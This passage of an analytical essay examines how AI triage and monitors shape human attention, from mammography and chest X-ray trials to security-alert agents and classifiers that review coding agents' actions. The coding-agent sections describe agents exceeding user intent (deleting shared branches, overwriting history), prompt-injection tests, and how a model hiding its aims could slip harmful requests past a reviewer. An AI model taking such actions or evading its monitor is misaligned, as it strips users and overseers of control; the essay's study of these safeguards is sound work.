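For the radiologist who relied on the boxes, g was about 17 and l about 58, so the software had to mark 78 percent of the nodules to keep that radiologist's overall detection rate from falling. It marked 80 percent, and the rate rose only from 79 to 81 percent. A hospital could run the same test on its own staff by mixing in X-rays with known nodules that the software misses. With only three readers, the study can't show how common such reliance is.

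### Breaking a fixation

Cues usually add something to look at, but some researchers have tried removing the thing a person cannot stop looking at. Attentional tunneling means focusing on one thing for too long while neglecting others that matter more. Hinss and colleagues recount the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in Florida, in which the pilot, copilot and flight engineer were all busy with a broken light bulb and did not realize that the aircraft was losing altitude.

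Displays can encourage tunneling even when they put the information in one place. A head-up display projects flight data onto the pilot's view of the outside world, so the pilot doesn't have to look down at the instruments. In 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price noted that pilots using head-up displays sometimes failed to attend to the data and the outside world at the same time, although both were in view.

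Dehais and colleagues trace such failures to the way the brain protects a goal by suppressing information that competes with it. One network in the brain keeps attention on the task, and another redirects it to interruptions. Under heavy demand, stress or fatigue, the first can dominate the second. Another alarm may then fail as the earlier ones did, because the person is no longer open to interruption.

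One countermeasure from Dehais's line of research briefly removes or changes the display that the pilot is staring at. If a pilot is absorbed in a navigation map while the aircraft sinks toward high ground, the software could replace the map with the altitude for a moment. The pilot doesn't need to notice a new signal elsewhere, because the change happens where they are already looking. This only works for things that software controls, so it could not have removed the light bulb that held the crew's attention on Flight 401.

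The method also depends on a correct diagnosis. A long stare may mean that the pilot is tunneling, that the pilot's mind has wandered, or that the display really is the most important thing in the cockpit. If 5 percent of long stares are tunneling and a detector is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the pilot is tunneling, then by the formula for false overload calls, 68 percent of its interventions would interrupt a pilot who was not tunneling. Such a system is worthwhile only if breaking a real fixation does more than twice as much good as an unnecessary interruption does harm. A half-second gap in a map during cruise would probably meet that standard, but removing the airspeed just before landing would not.

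Software that correctly detects tunneling must also identify what the pilot should be looking at instead. If it is wrong about the situation, it will pull attention from a real problem to a false one. Operators who suspect an automated system is wrong are also likely to stare at it while they work out why, so a fixation detector could interrupt them just as they were about to catch the error.

### Cameras that watch drivers

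Driver monitoring has brought attention management to ordinary cars. An infrared camera near the steering wheel films the driver's face, and software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. The software classifies the gaze by area, such as the road, the mirrors or the driver's lap, and times how long the eyes stay away from the road. It may also treat long eyelid closures as a sign of drowsiness.

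Since July 2026, the European Union's General Safety Regulation has required all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. Under its technical rules, the system must warn drivers once they have looked down for 6 seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 kilometers an hour, or for 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. At 90 kilometers an hour, a car covers about 88 meters in 3.5 seconds. Warnings typically escalate from a symbol or chime to a louder sound or a vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, some partially automated cars switch off the assistance or slow to a stop.

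A limit on how long a driver can look away continuously is easy to understand and test, but drivers can also learn to stay under it. A driver who repeatedly looked at a phone for 3 seconds and at the road for 1 second would never reach a limit of 3.5 seconds, yet their eyes would be off the road 75 percent of the time. Drivers can learn the limit from the warnings, so the system could end up training them to glance up just often enough to avoid one. Adding up the time spent looking away over the past half minute would detect this pattern.

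Monitoring matters most in cars that do part of the driving. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi, which found that partial automation did not significantly reduce drivers' mental workload but was associated with more distraction and more activities unrelated to driving. Drivers may therefore give less attention to the road without their workload getting any lighter.

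A camera is also much better at detecting some kinds of distraction than others. Halin and colleagues had 29 people make six simulated drives of about eight minutes each. During half of the drives, a voice asked them to add numbers such as 83 and 42, a task chosen because it resembles a demanding phone conversation. A driver can do such sums while looking straight ahead, so a system that only timed glances away from the road would not detect the distraction.

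The drivers could switch on or off, whenever they liked, an adaptive cruise control that keeps a set speed and slows for the car in front. They used it less in the more complex traffic, but doing sums did not significantly change how much they used it. A car therefore could not have inferred from this use whether its driver was mentally occupied either.

Radiology offers the clearest evidence that people can look at something without noticing it. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students’ self-monitoring and learning* distinguishes between missed abnormalities that the reader never looked at and those the reader looked at but did not recognize. Radiologists have even looked longer at abnormalities they missed than at ones they found. If the same is true of driving, a driver who looks at the road for a long time could be struggling to make sense of it.

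A better monitor could check whether the driver looked at each hazard the car detected and then responded to it, for instance by braking for a pedestrian. But it could not check this for hazards the car failed to detect, which are the ones a partially automated car most needs its driver to handle.

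## AI that chooses which cases a radiologist or security analyst examines

Triage software sorts cases by risk or urgency before a person sees them. It can move a case up or down the queue, change how much scrutiny the case gets, or close it without showing it to anyone. If the software underrates a dangerous case and moves it down the queue, people find the danger later. If it reduces scrutiny, they are more likely to miss the danger. If it closes the case, they will find the danger only if someone audits the closed cases.

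### How a low rank delays a case

Suppose that 20 chest X-rays are waiting and a radiologist reads one every six minutes. The fifth to arrive shows a collapsed lung.

| How the queue treats it | X-rays ahead of it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 4 | 24 minutes |
| AI correctly ranks it first | 0 | None |
| AI wrongly ranks it last | 19 | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| AI wrongly ranks it last, and five higher-ranked X-rays arrive every hour | 19 at first | 3 hours 48 minutes |

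If n X-rays are ahead of the case, the radiologist reads c an hour, and a higher-ranked ones arrive every hour, then

wait in hours = n / (c − a)

If ten higher-ranked X-rays arrived every hour, the radiologist would never reach a lower-ranked one showing a collapsed lung, and the ranking would have the same effect as removing it from the queue. A hospital can prevent this by moving any X-ray to the front once it has waited for, say, an hour.

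Reordering is still worthwhile if the ranking is usually right and some cases are much more urgent than others. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a clinic for disadvantaged patients, who often face long delays after an abnormal mammogram. The clinic used Mirai, a free AI model, to speed up the evaluation of the women most likely to have cancer.

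### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence on changing how much scrutiny cases get comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's breast screening program. European programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis that found two readers detect about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one. But many countries are short of radiologists, and most second readings are of healthy women.

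Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists first read the image without these marks, then turned them on. If the software failed to produce a score, the mammogram got the standard double reading.

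Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The 1.2 percent of mammograms with the highest risk scores, which the worklist flagged for prompt attention, contained more than half of the cancers found.

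Lång and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the score while reading. They hoped that a high score would make radiologists more willing to report a cancer and that a low score would reduce false alarms. But one wrong score removes several protections at once. A cancer with a score of 5 has no second reader and no marks, and its only reader has good reason to expect a healthy breast. The six cancers found among the low scores are therefore not a reliable count of how many there were.

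*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the cancers that appeared later.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
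| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They did not always follow the software's ratings. They called back only 39 percent of the women whose mammograms it had rated highest risk, although they were instructed to call back all of them except obvious false alarms.

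### Why interval cancers are the better test

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. It is usually found because the woman notices a symptom, regardless of the score the AI gave her mammogram. The number of cancers found at screening depends on what the radiologists noticed, which the AI influenced. A triage system could raise that number by finding many extra cancers among high-scoring mammograms while missing dangerous ones among low-scoring mammograms.

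The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower in the AI group, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so AI-supported reading met this criterion. The trial is good evidence that the triage did not cause a large increase in missed cancers, but it did not establish a reduction.

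Interval cancers are also a somewhat insensitive measure, because many were not visible at the earlier screening. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20 to 30 percent had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. If the figure is 25 percent and the triage affects only these visible cancers, an 18 percent rise in all interval cancers would require a 72 percent rise in missed visible cancers. The trial can't quite rule out such a rise, though its best estimate is a decrease.

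Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and that the AI group did not have more of the low-grade cancers that may never spread. Harmless cancers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

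Contrary to the trend, radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40). The difference could easily be chance, but lobular cancers can be subtle on a mammogram, and an earlier Spanish study had a similar result.

MASAI tested triage, visible risk scores and marks together, so the contribution of each is unknown. At least one human read every mammogram.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

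*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spanish trial that applied two reading strategies to the same 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, the software labeled low-risk examinations, those with scores of 1 to 7, as normal without a human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

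The AI strategy cut the number of readings by 64 percent and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading. It also called back about 220 more women, an increase that exceeded the limit set for the trial.

Two radiologists also read the examinations that the software closed, so the trial shows more directly than most what the filter hid. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the software closed 19,917 examinations, 11 of which contained cancers that standard reading found. The two strategies together found 252 cancers, so the filter showed radiologists 241 of them, or 96 percent. With AI support, they caught 228 of those 241, or 95 percent. Standard reading caught 79 percent of the 252. By the break-even rule, the filter had to show at least 0.79 / 0.95, or 83 percent, of the cancers, well below the 96 percent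 it showed.

Cancers that both strategies missed would not change which one found more. But they could mean that the filter hid more than 4 percent of cancers, because the examinations it closed had two readings and the others had four. Interval cancers could not show whether this happened, because every woman went through both strategies.

Nine of the 11 hidden cancers were in tomosynthesis, a type of mammography that builds up a three-dimensional image. That is about one cancer per 1,000 closed tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one per 5,400 closed ordinary mammograms. The rate for ordinary mammograms is close to the one in MASAI, which used the same scores and software version. A hospital might therefore reasonably close low-risk ordinary mammograms but keep one reader for tomosynthesis.

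### Chest X-rays that AI signs off as normal

Chest X-rays are harder to triage than mammograms because they can show dozens of different problems. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that sorts normal X-rays from abnormal ones. The table uses the review's counts for five of these studies. The counts are approximate because the reviewers reconstructed most of them from published accuracy figures.

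| Setting | Share of X-rays closed | Abnormal X-rays among those closed | Share of abnormal X-rays still shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive screening, Moscow | 55% | 290 of 315,491 (0.09%) | 99.9% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 72% | 749 of 936,252 (0.08%) | 96% |
| Several sites, India | 99.8% | 1,011 of 1,010,825 (0.10%) | 67% |
| General hospital, Singapore | 29% | 299 of 5,989 (5%) | 98% |
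| Hospitals, Denmark | 9% | 10 of 130 (8%) | 99% |

In the three screening studies, about one closed X-ray in 1,000 was abnormal. But the Moscow system closed almost none of the abnormal X-rays, while the Indian one closed a third of them. A manager who audited only the closed X-rays would miss this difference, because finding it also requires knowing how many abnormal X-rays reached the radiologists.

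The Moscow result looks too good. It implies that 45 percent of people in preventive screening had an abnormal X-ray, whereas the review gives a usual range of 1 to 20 percent, and it includes no false alarms. Most likely, every X-ray that the software did not close was counted as abnormal. If only 1 percent of the X-rays were abnormal, the 290 misses would mean that the software showed radiologists 95 percent of the abnormal ones, not 99.9 percent. Vasilev and colleagues, who also ran the Moscow study, conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. That is premature, since only two of the 11 studies tested the software on patients as they arrived.

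The share of X-rays closed can also be misleading. Schalekamp and colleagues found in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* that AI could identify half of the normal X-rays in Dutch hospitals. But only 29 percent of the X-rays were normal, so the workload would fall by 15 percent. The review, however, lists the AI in this study as closing 53 percent of all X-rays.

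The results of triage depend heavily on where a hospital sets the threshold. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that triage left cancer detection almost unchanged and reduced recalls by 11 percent. The agreement among its studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because each had set its threshold to match the screening program's past detection rate. A threshold chosen this way may not suit new images. Google's mammography system needed a new threshold when researchers ran it on 9,266 live cases in Britain's National Health Service, because the images differed too much from the earlier data, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

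Human readers missed many cancers in the same study. With 39 months of follow-up, the first radiologist to read each mammogram had caught 44 percent of the cancers, and the AI had caught 54 percent. Those cancers include some that nobody could have seen when the mammogram was taken.

### What regulators allow

European regulators have begun to accept imaging reports produced without a radiologist. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, received the first European certification for software that independently reports chest X-rays with no abnormality. In September 2026, the company Vara received certification to do the same for normal breast screening examinations in 32 European countries, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

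The United Kingdom does not allow AI to report chest X-rays autonomously. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that UK radiation rules require a human to sign every report and define a report as an evaluation of the patient's situation, not just the image. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal, but software that analyses only the image would close the case.

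Nash and colleagues favor cautious adoption but point out that hospitals would lose an important safety check. Hospitals now find errors by comparing one radiologist's report with another's, which is impossible if no radiologist has read the X-ray. They suggest having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. This would also keep some normal X-rays in the radiologists' workload. Otherwise, they might read one difficult case after another, which could dull their sense of what normal looks like.

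In the United States, the emphasis is still on a radiologist's approval. In June 2026, the Food and Drug Administration gave a "breakthrough" designation to software that drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check (Hall, 2026). The designation speeds up review but is not an approval. In an informal poll by the RSNA, a radiology society, 68 percent of respondents agreed that AI was not ready to interpret chest X-rays on its own. Radiologists have an obvious interest in that answer, but the lack of trials also supports it.

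### How AI agents handle security alerts

A security operations center is a team that watches an organization's computers for attacks. Its software raises an alert whenever something matches a suspicious pattern, and most alerts are harmless. A survey by the security company Vectra AI, which Conklin and colleagues cite, found that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67 percent of them. Vectra sells products that reduce alerts, so the figures may be high, but many alerts would go unread even if the true figures were much lower. Analysts cope by learning which types are usually harmless and ignoring them, which amounts to using a filter that nobody has tested.

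An AI agent can investigate each alert before an analyst sees it. Suppose an employee's account logs in from another country at three in the morning. The agent checks whether the employee is traveling, whether the laptop is recognized, and whether the account has done anything else unusual. It then writes up its reasoning and gives a verdict. If it is confident the login is harmless, it closes the alert. Otherwise it escalates to an analyst, usually with a summary of the evidence. The agent can therefore affect the order in which analysts review alerts, how closely they review them, and whether they see an alert at all.

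The agent can make mistakes when its information is incomplete. If a thief has stolen the laptop of an employee who really is abroad, every record the agent checks will look normal. Attackers can also study which alerts the agent closes and imitate the activity in them, whereas tumors do not adapt to screening software.

### What independent studies have measured

Independent research has so far focused much more on how analysts use language models than on which attacks the models miss. Conklin and colleagues know of only one study, by Singh and others in 2025, that followed analysts in a working security center over time. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports that that study covered 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over ten months. That is about seven queries per analyst per month, which is few for people who may face hundreds of alerts a day.

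The analysts mostly asked the model to explain obscure technical data, help them make sense of an event, or improve their writing, and they made the decisions themselves. Singh and others recommend that such tools present evidence rather than a recommended verdict, which would leave the analyst something to judge. But these analysts chose when to consult the model and had already seen the alert, so their habit of deciding for themselves is weak evidence about agents that close alerts before anyone has looked at them.

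*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes another study, which involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts wrote summaries with the model's help, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. The omissions matter for triage because an analyst who reads only the summary of an escalated alert can still miss the attack if the summary leaves out the detail that reveals it.

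Thurner, Jost and Horstmann (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners who had used language models in security work. The practitioners blamed problems less on the models than on unprepared security centers and people's tendency to over-rely on the models. Despite these concerns, they were keen to adopt the tools and felt they had little choice because of competition. Interviews can reveal this pressure but not how often it leads to a missed attack, and none of these studies reports a miss rate for an agent that closes alerts.

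A security center could measure its AI agent's miss rate by having colleagues stage harmless attacks without warning the analysts. If the colleagues staged 30 attacks and the agent escalated all of them, its true miss rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 10 percent. The center would also learn little about how often the agent misses attacks that use methods the colleagues had not thought of.

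### Which misses come to light

A missed breast cancer usually grows until someone finds it. In Sweden, a cancer registry records the diagnosis, and researchers can match it to the woman's last mammogram and the AI's score. But an intruder who copies a company's files and leaves may cause no noticeable problem. Even if the company discovers the theft a year later, it may already have deleted the logs that would show which alert the AI agent closed.

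If a share s of the missed cases eventually comes to light, then

total misses ≈ known misses / s

Suppose a security center learns of two missed intrusions in a year. It has probably missed about four in total if half of all missed intrusions come to light, but about 40 if only one in 20 does. The center has no good way to estimate this share, s, so it can't tell from two known misses whether its filter is excellent or terrible.

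Screening programs don't learn of every miss either. A slow-growing cancer missed in one round may be found in the next and mistaken for a new one. Feedback is also slow. MASAI's interval cancer results appeared more than three years after the last woman entered the trial in December 2022, by which time a hospital may be using newer software. Lång and colleagues plan to store the mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. A security center can similarly keep its logs and search them again later, but only for attacks that somebody else has already discovered.

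A screening program therefore has better grounds than a security center for letting AI close cases, if it keeps checking the registry and has radiologists reread some of the closed images. A security center should start by letting AI only reorder alerts, so that analysts can still examine any alert when they have time. If it lets an agent close alerts, it also needs random audits that use records the agent did not have.

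## AI agents that decide which of their actions a person reviews

A coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, creates risks through its own actions, whereas an AI agent in a security center judges events that other people and programs caused. A coding agent may delete files, change a live website or send private data to a stranger. Until 2026, the usual safeguard was for the agent to ask the user before each risky step. Now a second AI model often reviews these steps instead. It allows most, blocks some and leaves very few to the user.

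### Why developers moved away from permission prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve almost all of its requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports an approval rate of 93 percent, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports 97 percent. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless.

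Many users took steps to avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5 percent who allowed any command, and another 43 percent whose rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI had the same problem with its agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users inside the company allowed every command beginning with "python."

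Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) describes how an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro wrote a tool that sent each pending action to a small AI model. The model approved the routine actions, about 90 percent of the total, and passed the sensitive ones to a person.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for agents to ask less often. It models a reviewer who tires with every request, and finds that sending more actions for approval can make an agent less safe. The safest policy in the model sends only some of the risky actions. But the reviewer is simulated, so the model can't establish how many requests are too many for a real one.

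### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic replaced the prompts with auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most paid plans in August 2026 and on all plans later.

One case in Anthropic's log of incidents began when a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches." Branches are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. As Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains, Claude Code in auto mode would now check such a command in a fixed order:

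1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. It ignores rules so broad that they would let any code run.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a separate AI model, the classifier, before the action runs.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent learns the reason and either looks for a safer way or asks the user.

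The deletion would reach the classifier, which works in two stages. It first gives only a yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, it evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step. It should still block the deletion at this second stage, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

Anthropic tested both stages on real and artificial actions.

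| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

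In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A longer list of dangerous commands wouldn't fix these errors. The user could prevent them with a one-word answer, but isn't asked because the classifier treats the action as already approved.

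If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. When there is no user to ask, as in an automated overnight job, the agent skips the blocked action and carries on with other work.

This trigger responds only to the agent's behavior, whereas the submarine design adjusts the amount of review to the technician's load. It is useful against an agent that repeatedly tries to cross a boundary. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would be blocked 20 times after about 5,000 harmless actions. And a disastrous command that the classifier allows doesn't count toward either limit.

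### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run commands without internet access. A second Codex agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of auto-review with 10,000 Codex actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

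The table compares the two systems, using Anthropic's descriptions of auto mode and OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Main actions that skip review | Reading files, editing the project folder | Anything the sandbox allows |
| What the reviewing model sees | The user's messages and most of the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
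| Limit on blocked actions | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| What happens at the limit | The user gets prompts again | The agent's turn ends |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems differ most in what the reviewing model is given. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and withholds the results of the agent's actions because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. When the researchers included both, the classifier did worse on dangerous actions. But without the results, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123," the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. OpenAI's reviewer can check, but it also reads the agent's own account of what happened.

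In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted. It also stopped 99.3 percent of prompt injections across three types, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still found ways to mislead Auto-review. It also does not monitor what happens in the sandbox, and a model that was hiding its aims could make a harmful request look harmless.

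A test commissioned by Anthropic is evidence that its Claude models were harder to hijack than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but not that Claude's auto mode was a better reviewer than OpenAI's Auto-review. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But without a reviewing model, only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate without a reviewer was 19.03 percent, so Auto-review prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

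### One dangerous command among the prompts

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with people. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

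Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier stopped 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often one stopped a command that the other missed, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

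If the testers had also reviewed everything, they and the classifier together would have stopped only six more commands (943 instead of 937), raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers stopped 14.6 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2 percent of those it missed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 missed commands, not 6. Apparently, some commands were hard for both the testers and the classifier to catch. A company that relies on people to catch what a classifier misses should therefore expect them to stop a smaller share of those commands than they stop on average.

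Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely cause, and so is habit, since every earlier prompt had been ordinary. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic designed the study, sells the product and published the results in its announcement of the new default. That calls for caution, but the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for a favorable choice of statistics to explain. The more important doubts are about how well the test resembles real work.

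The testers had nothing of their own at risk. A developer has more reason to stop a command that would erase their company's customer database, and is more likely to recognize the database's name, so real developers might do considerably better than 13.6 percent. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which should have made them easy for both the testers and the classifier to catch. An earlier version of the classifier caught 83 percent of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's March test. Anthropic did not say how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few, the 116 misses could be mostly repeats of one or two commands.

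Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't distinguish people who check every prompt from people who happened to be paying attention when that one appeared. The distinction matters because auto mode, as Anthropic's engineers conceded in March, was arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviewed each action.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, all from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

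This comparison is much weaker than the experiment. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so they may have differed in skill or in the work they did. The flagging could also create a difference by itself. Suppose that each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of which involved serious harm, but the software flagged 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The shares of flagged sessions that involved serious harm would then be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. The bias could also run in the other direction. Anthropic would have to publish the rate of harm among all sessions for readers to tell how the flagging affected the comparison.

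Nobody has yet tested people who see only a few selected prompts. They might do much better than Anthropic's testers, because they would be less tired and a larger share of their prompts would be dangerous. Or they might check less carefully, knowing that a classifier had already checked the command.

An agent could prompt users only about the actions that the classifier's first stage flags and its second stage clears. By Anthropic's March figures, those are about 8 percent of harmless actions and 10 percent of dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions would produce about 810 extra prompts, one of them for a dangerous action. A user who notices 13.6 percent of dangerous commands would probably approve it. To be worth the interruptions, selective prompting needs a filter that is much better at separating dangerous actions from harmless ones.

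### Where users push back

Claude Code can also write a plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. This suggests that people engage more when they review what the agent should do than when they review a single command. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, and there is only one to read. With a command, the user has to work out what it does and how it fits into the task.

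However, the two percentages don't measure how well people catch errors. Users often send a plan back because they have changed their minds or would prefer another approach, and plans probably have more problems than commands do. Approving a good plan also doesn't guarantee safe actions. An agent with a good plan to "remove unused files" may still be wrong about which files are unused.

People are also easy to lead on larger questions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study a data set with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points, the analysts had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip decided which one their agent would favor. They chose the agent's method 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments when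 justifying their decisions, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. A person who approves an agent's plan may therefore be contributing less judgment than they think, although following the agent was not a mistake in this study, since both methods were defensible.

Some experienced users choose which actions to review based on what is at stake. A cloud engineer in Vorwerck's article checks each action by hand when working on live systems. Two others let auto mode handle their coding but want to see anything that Claude sends to another person. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they are not typical, but the practice is sensible because it keeps the number of prompts low and reserves them for actions that the user understands and can't easily undo.

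### The case that agents wear down their overseers

The design of coding agents may partly explain the testers' poor results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents in ways that weaken the people meant to oversee them.

Mitchell and colleagues start from the fact that the user must get a job done while also supervising the agent doing it. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, then asks for a decision on one isolated step. To answer well, the user would have to reconstruct what the agent has done and where it is heading, but most people take shortcuts instead. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

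The longer-term worry is the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer."

The decline after 50 prompts in Anthropic's study fits this argument's claim about attention. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker and comes mostly from other kinds of automation, users' own reports, and research on general AI use, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that followed users of coding agents over time and measured how many errors they caught.

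Their remedies include:

- having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- asking a question at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on
- grouping related actions so that the user can review them together
- planting known errors in the agent's work to test whether the user is still checking
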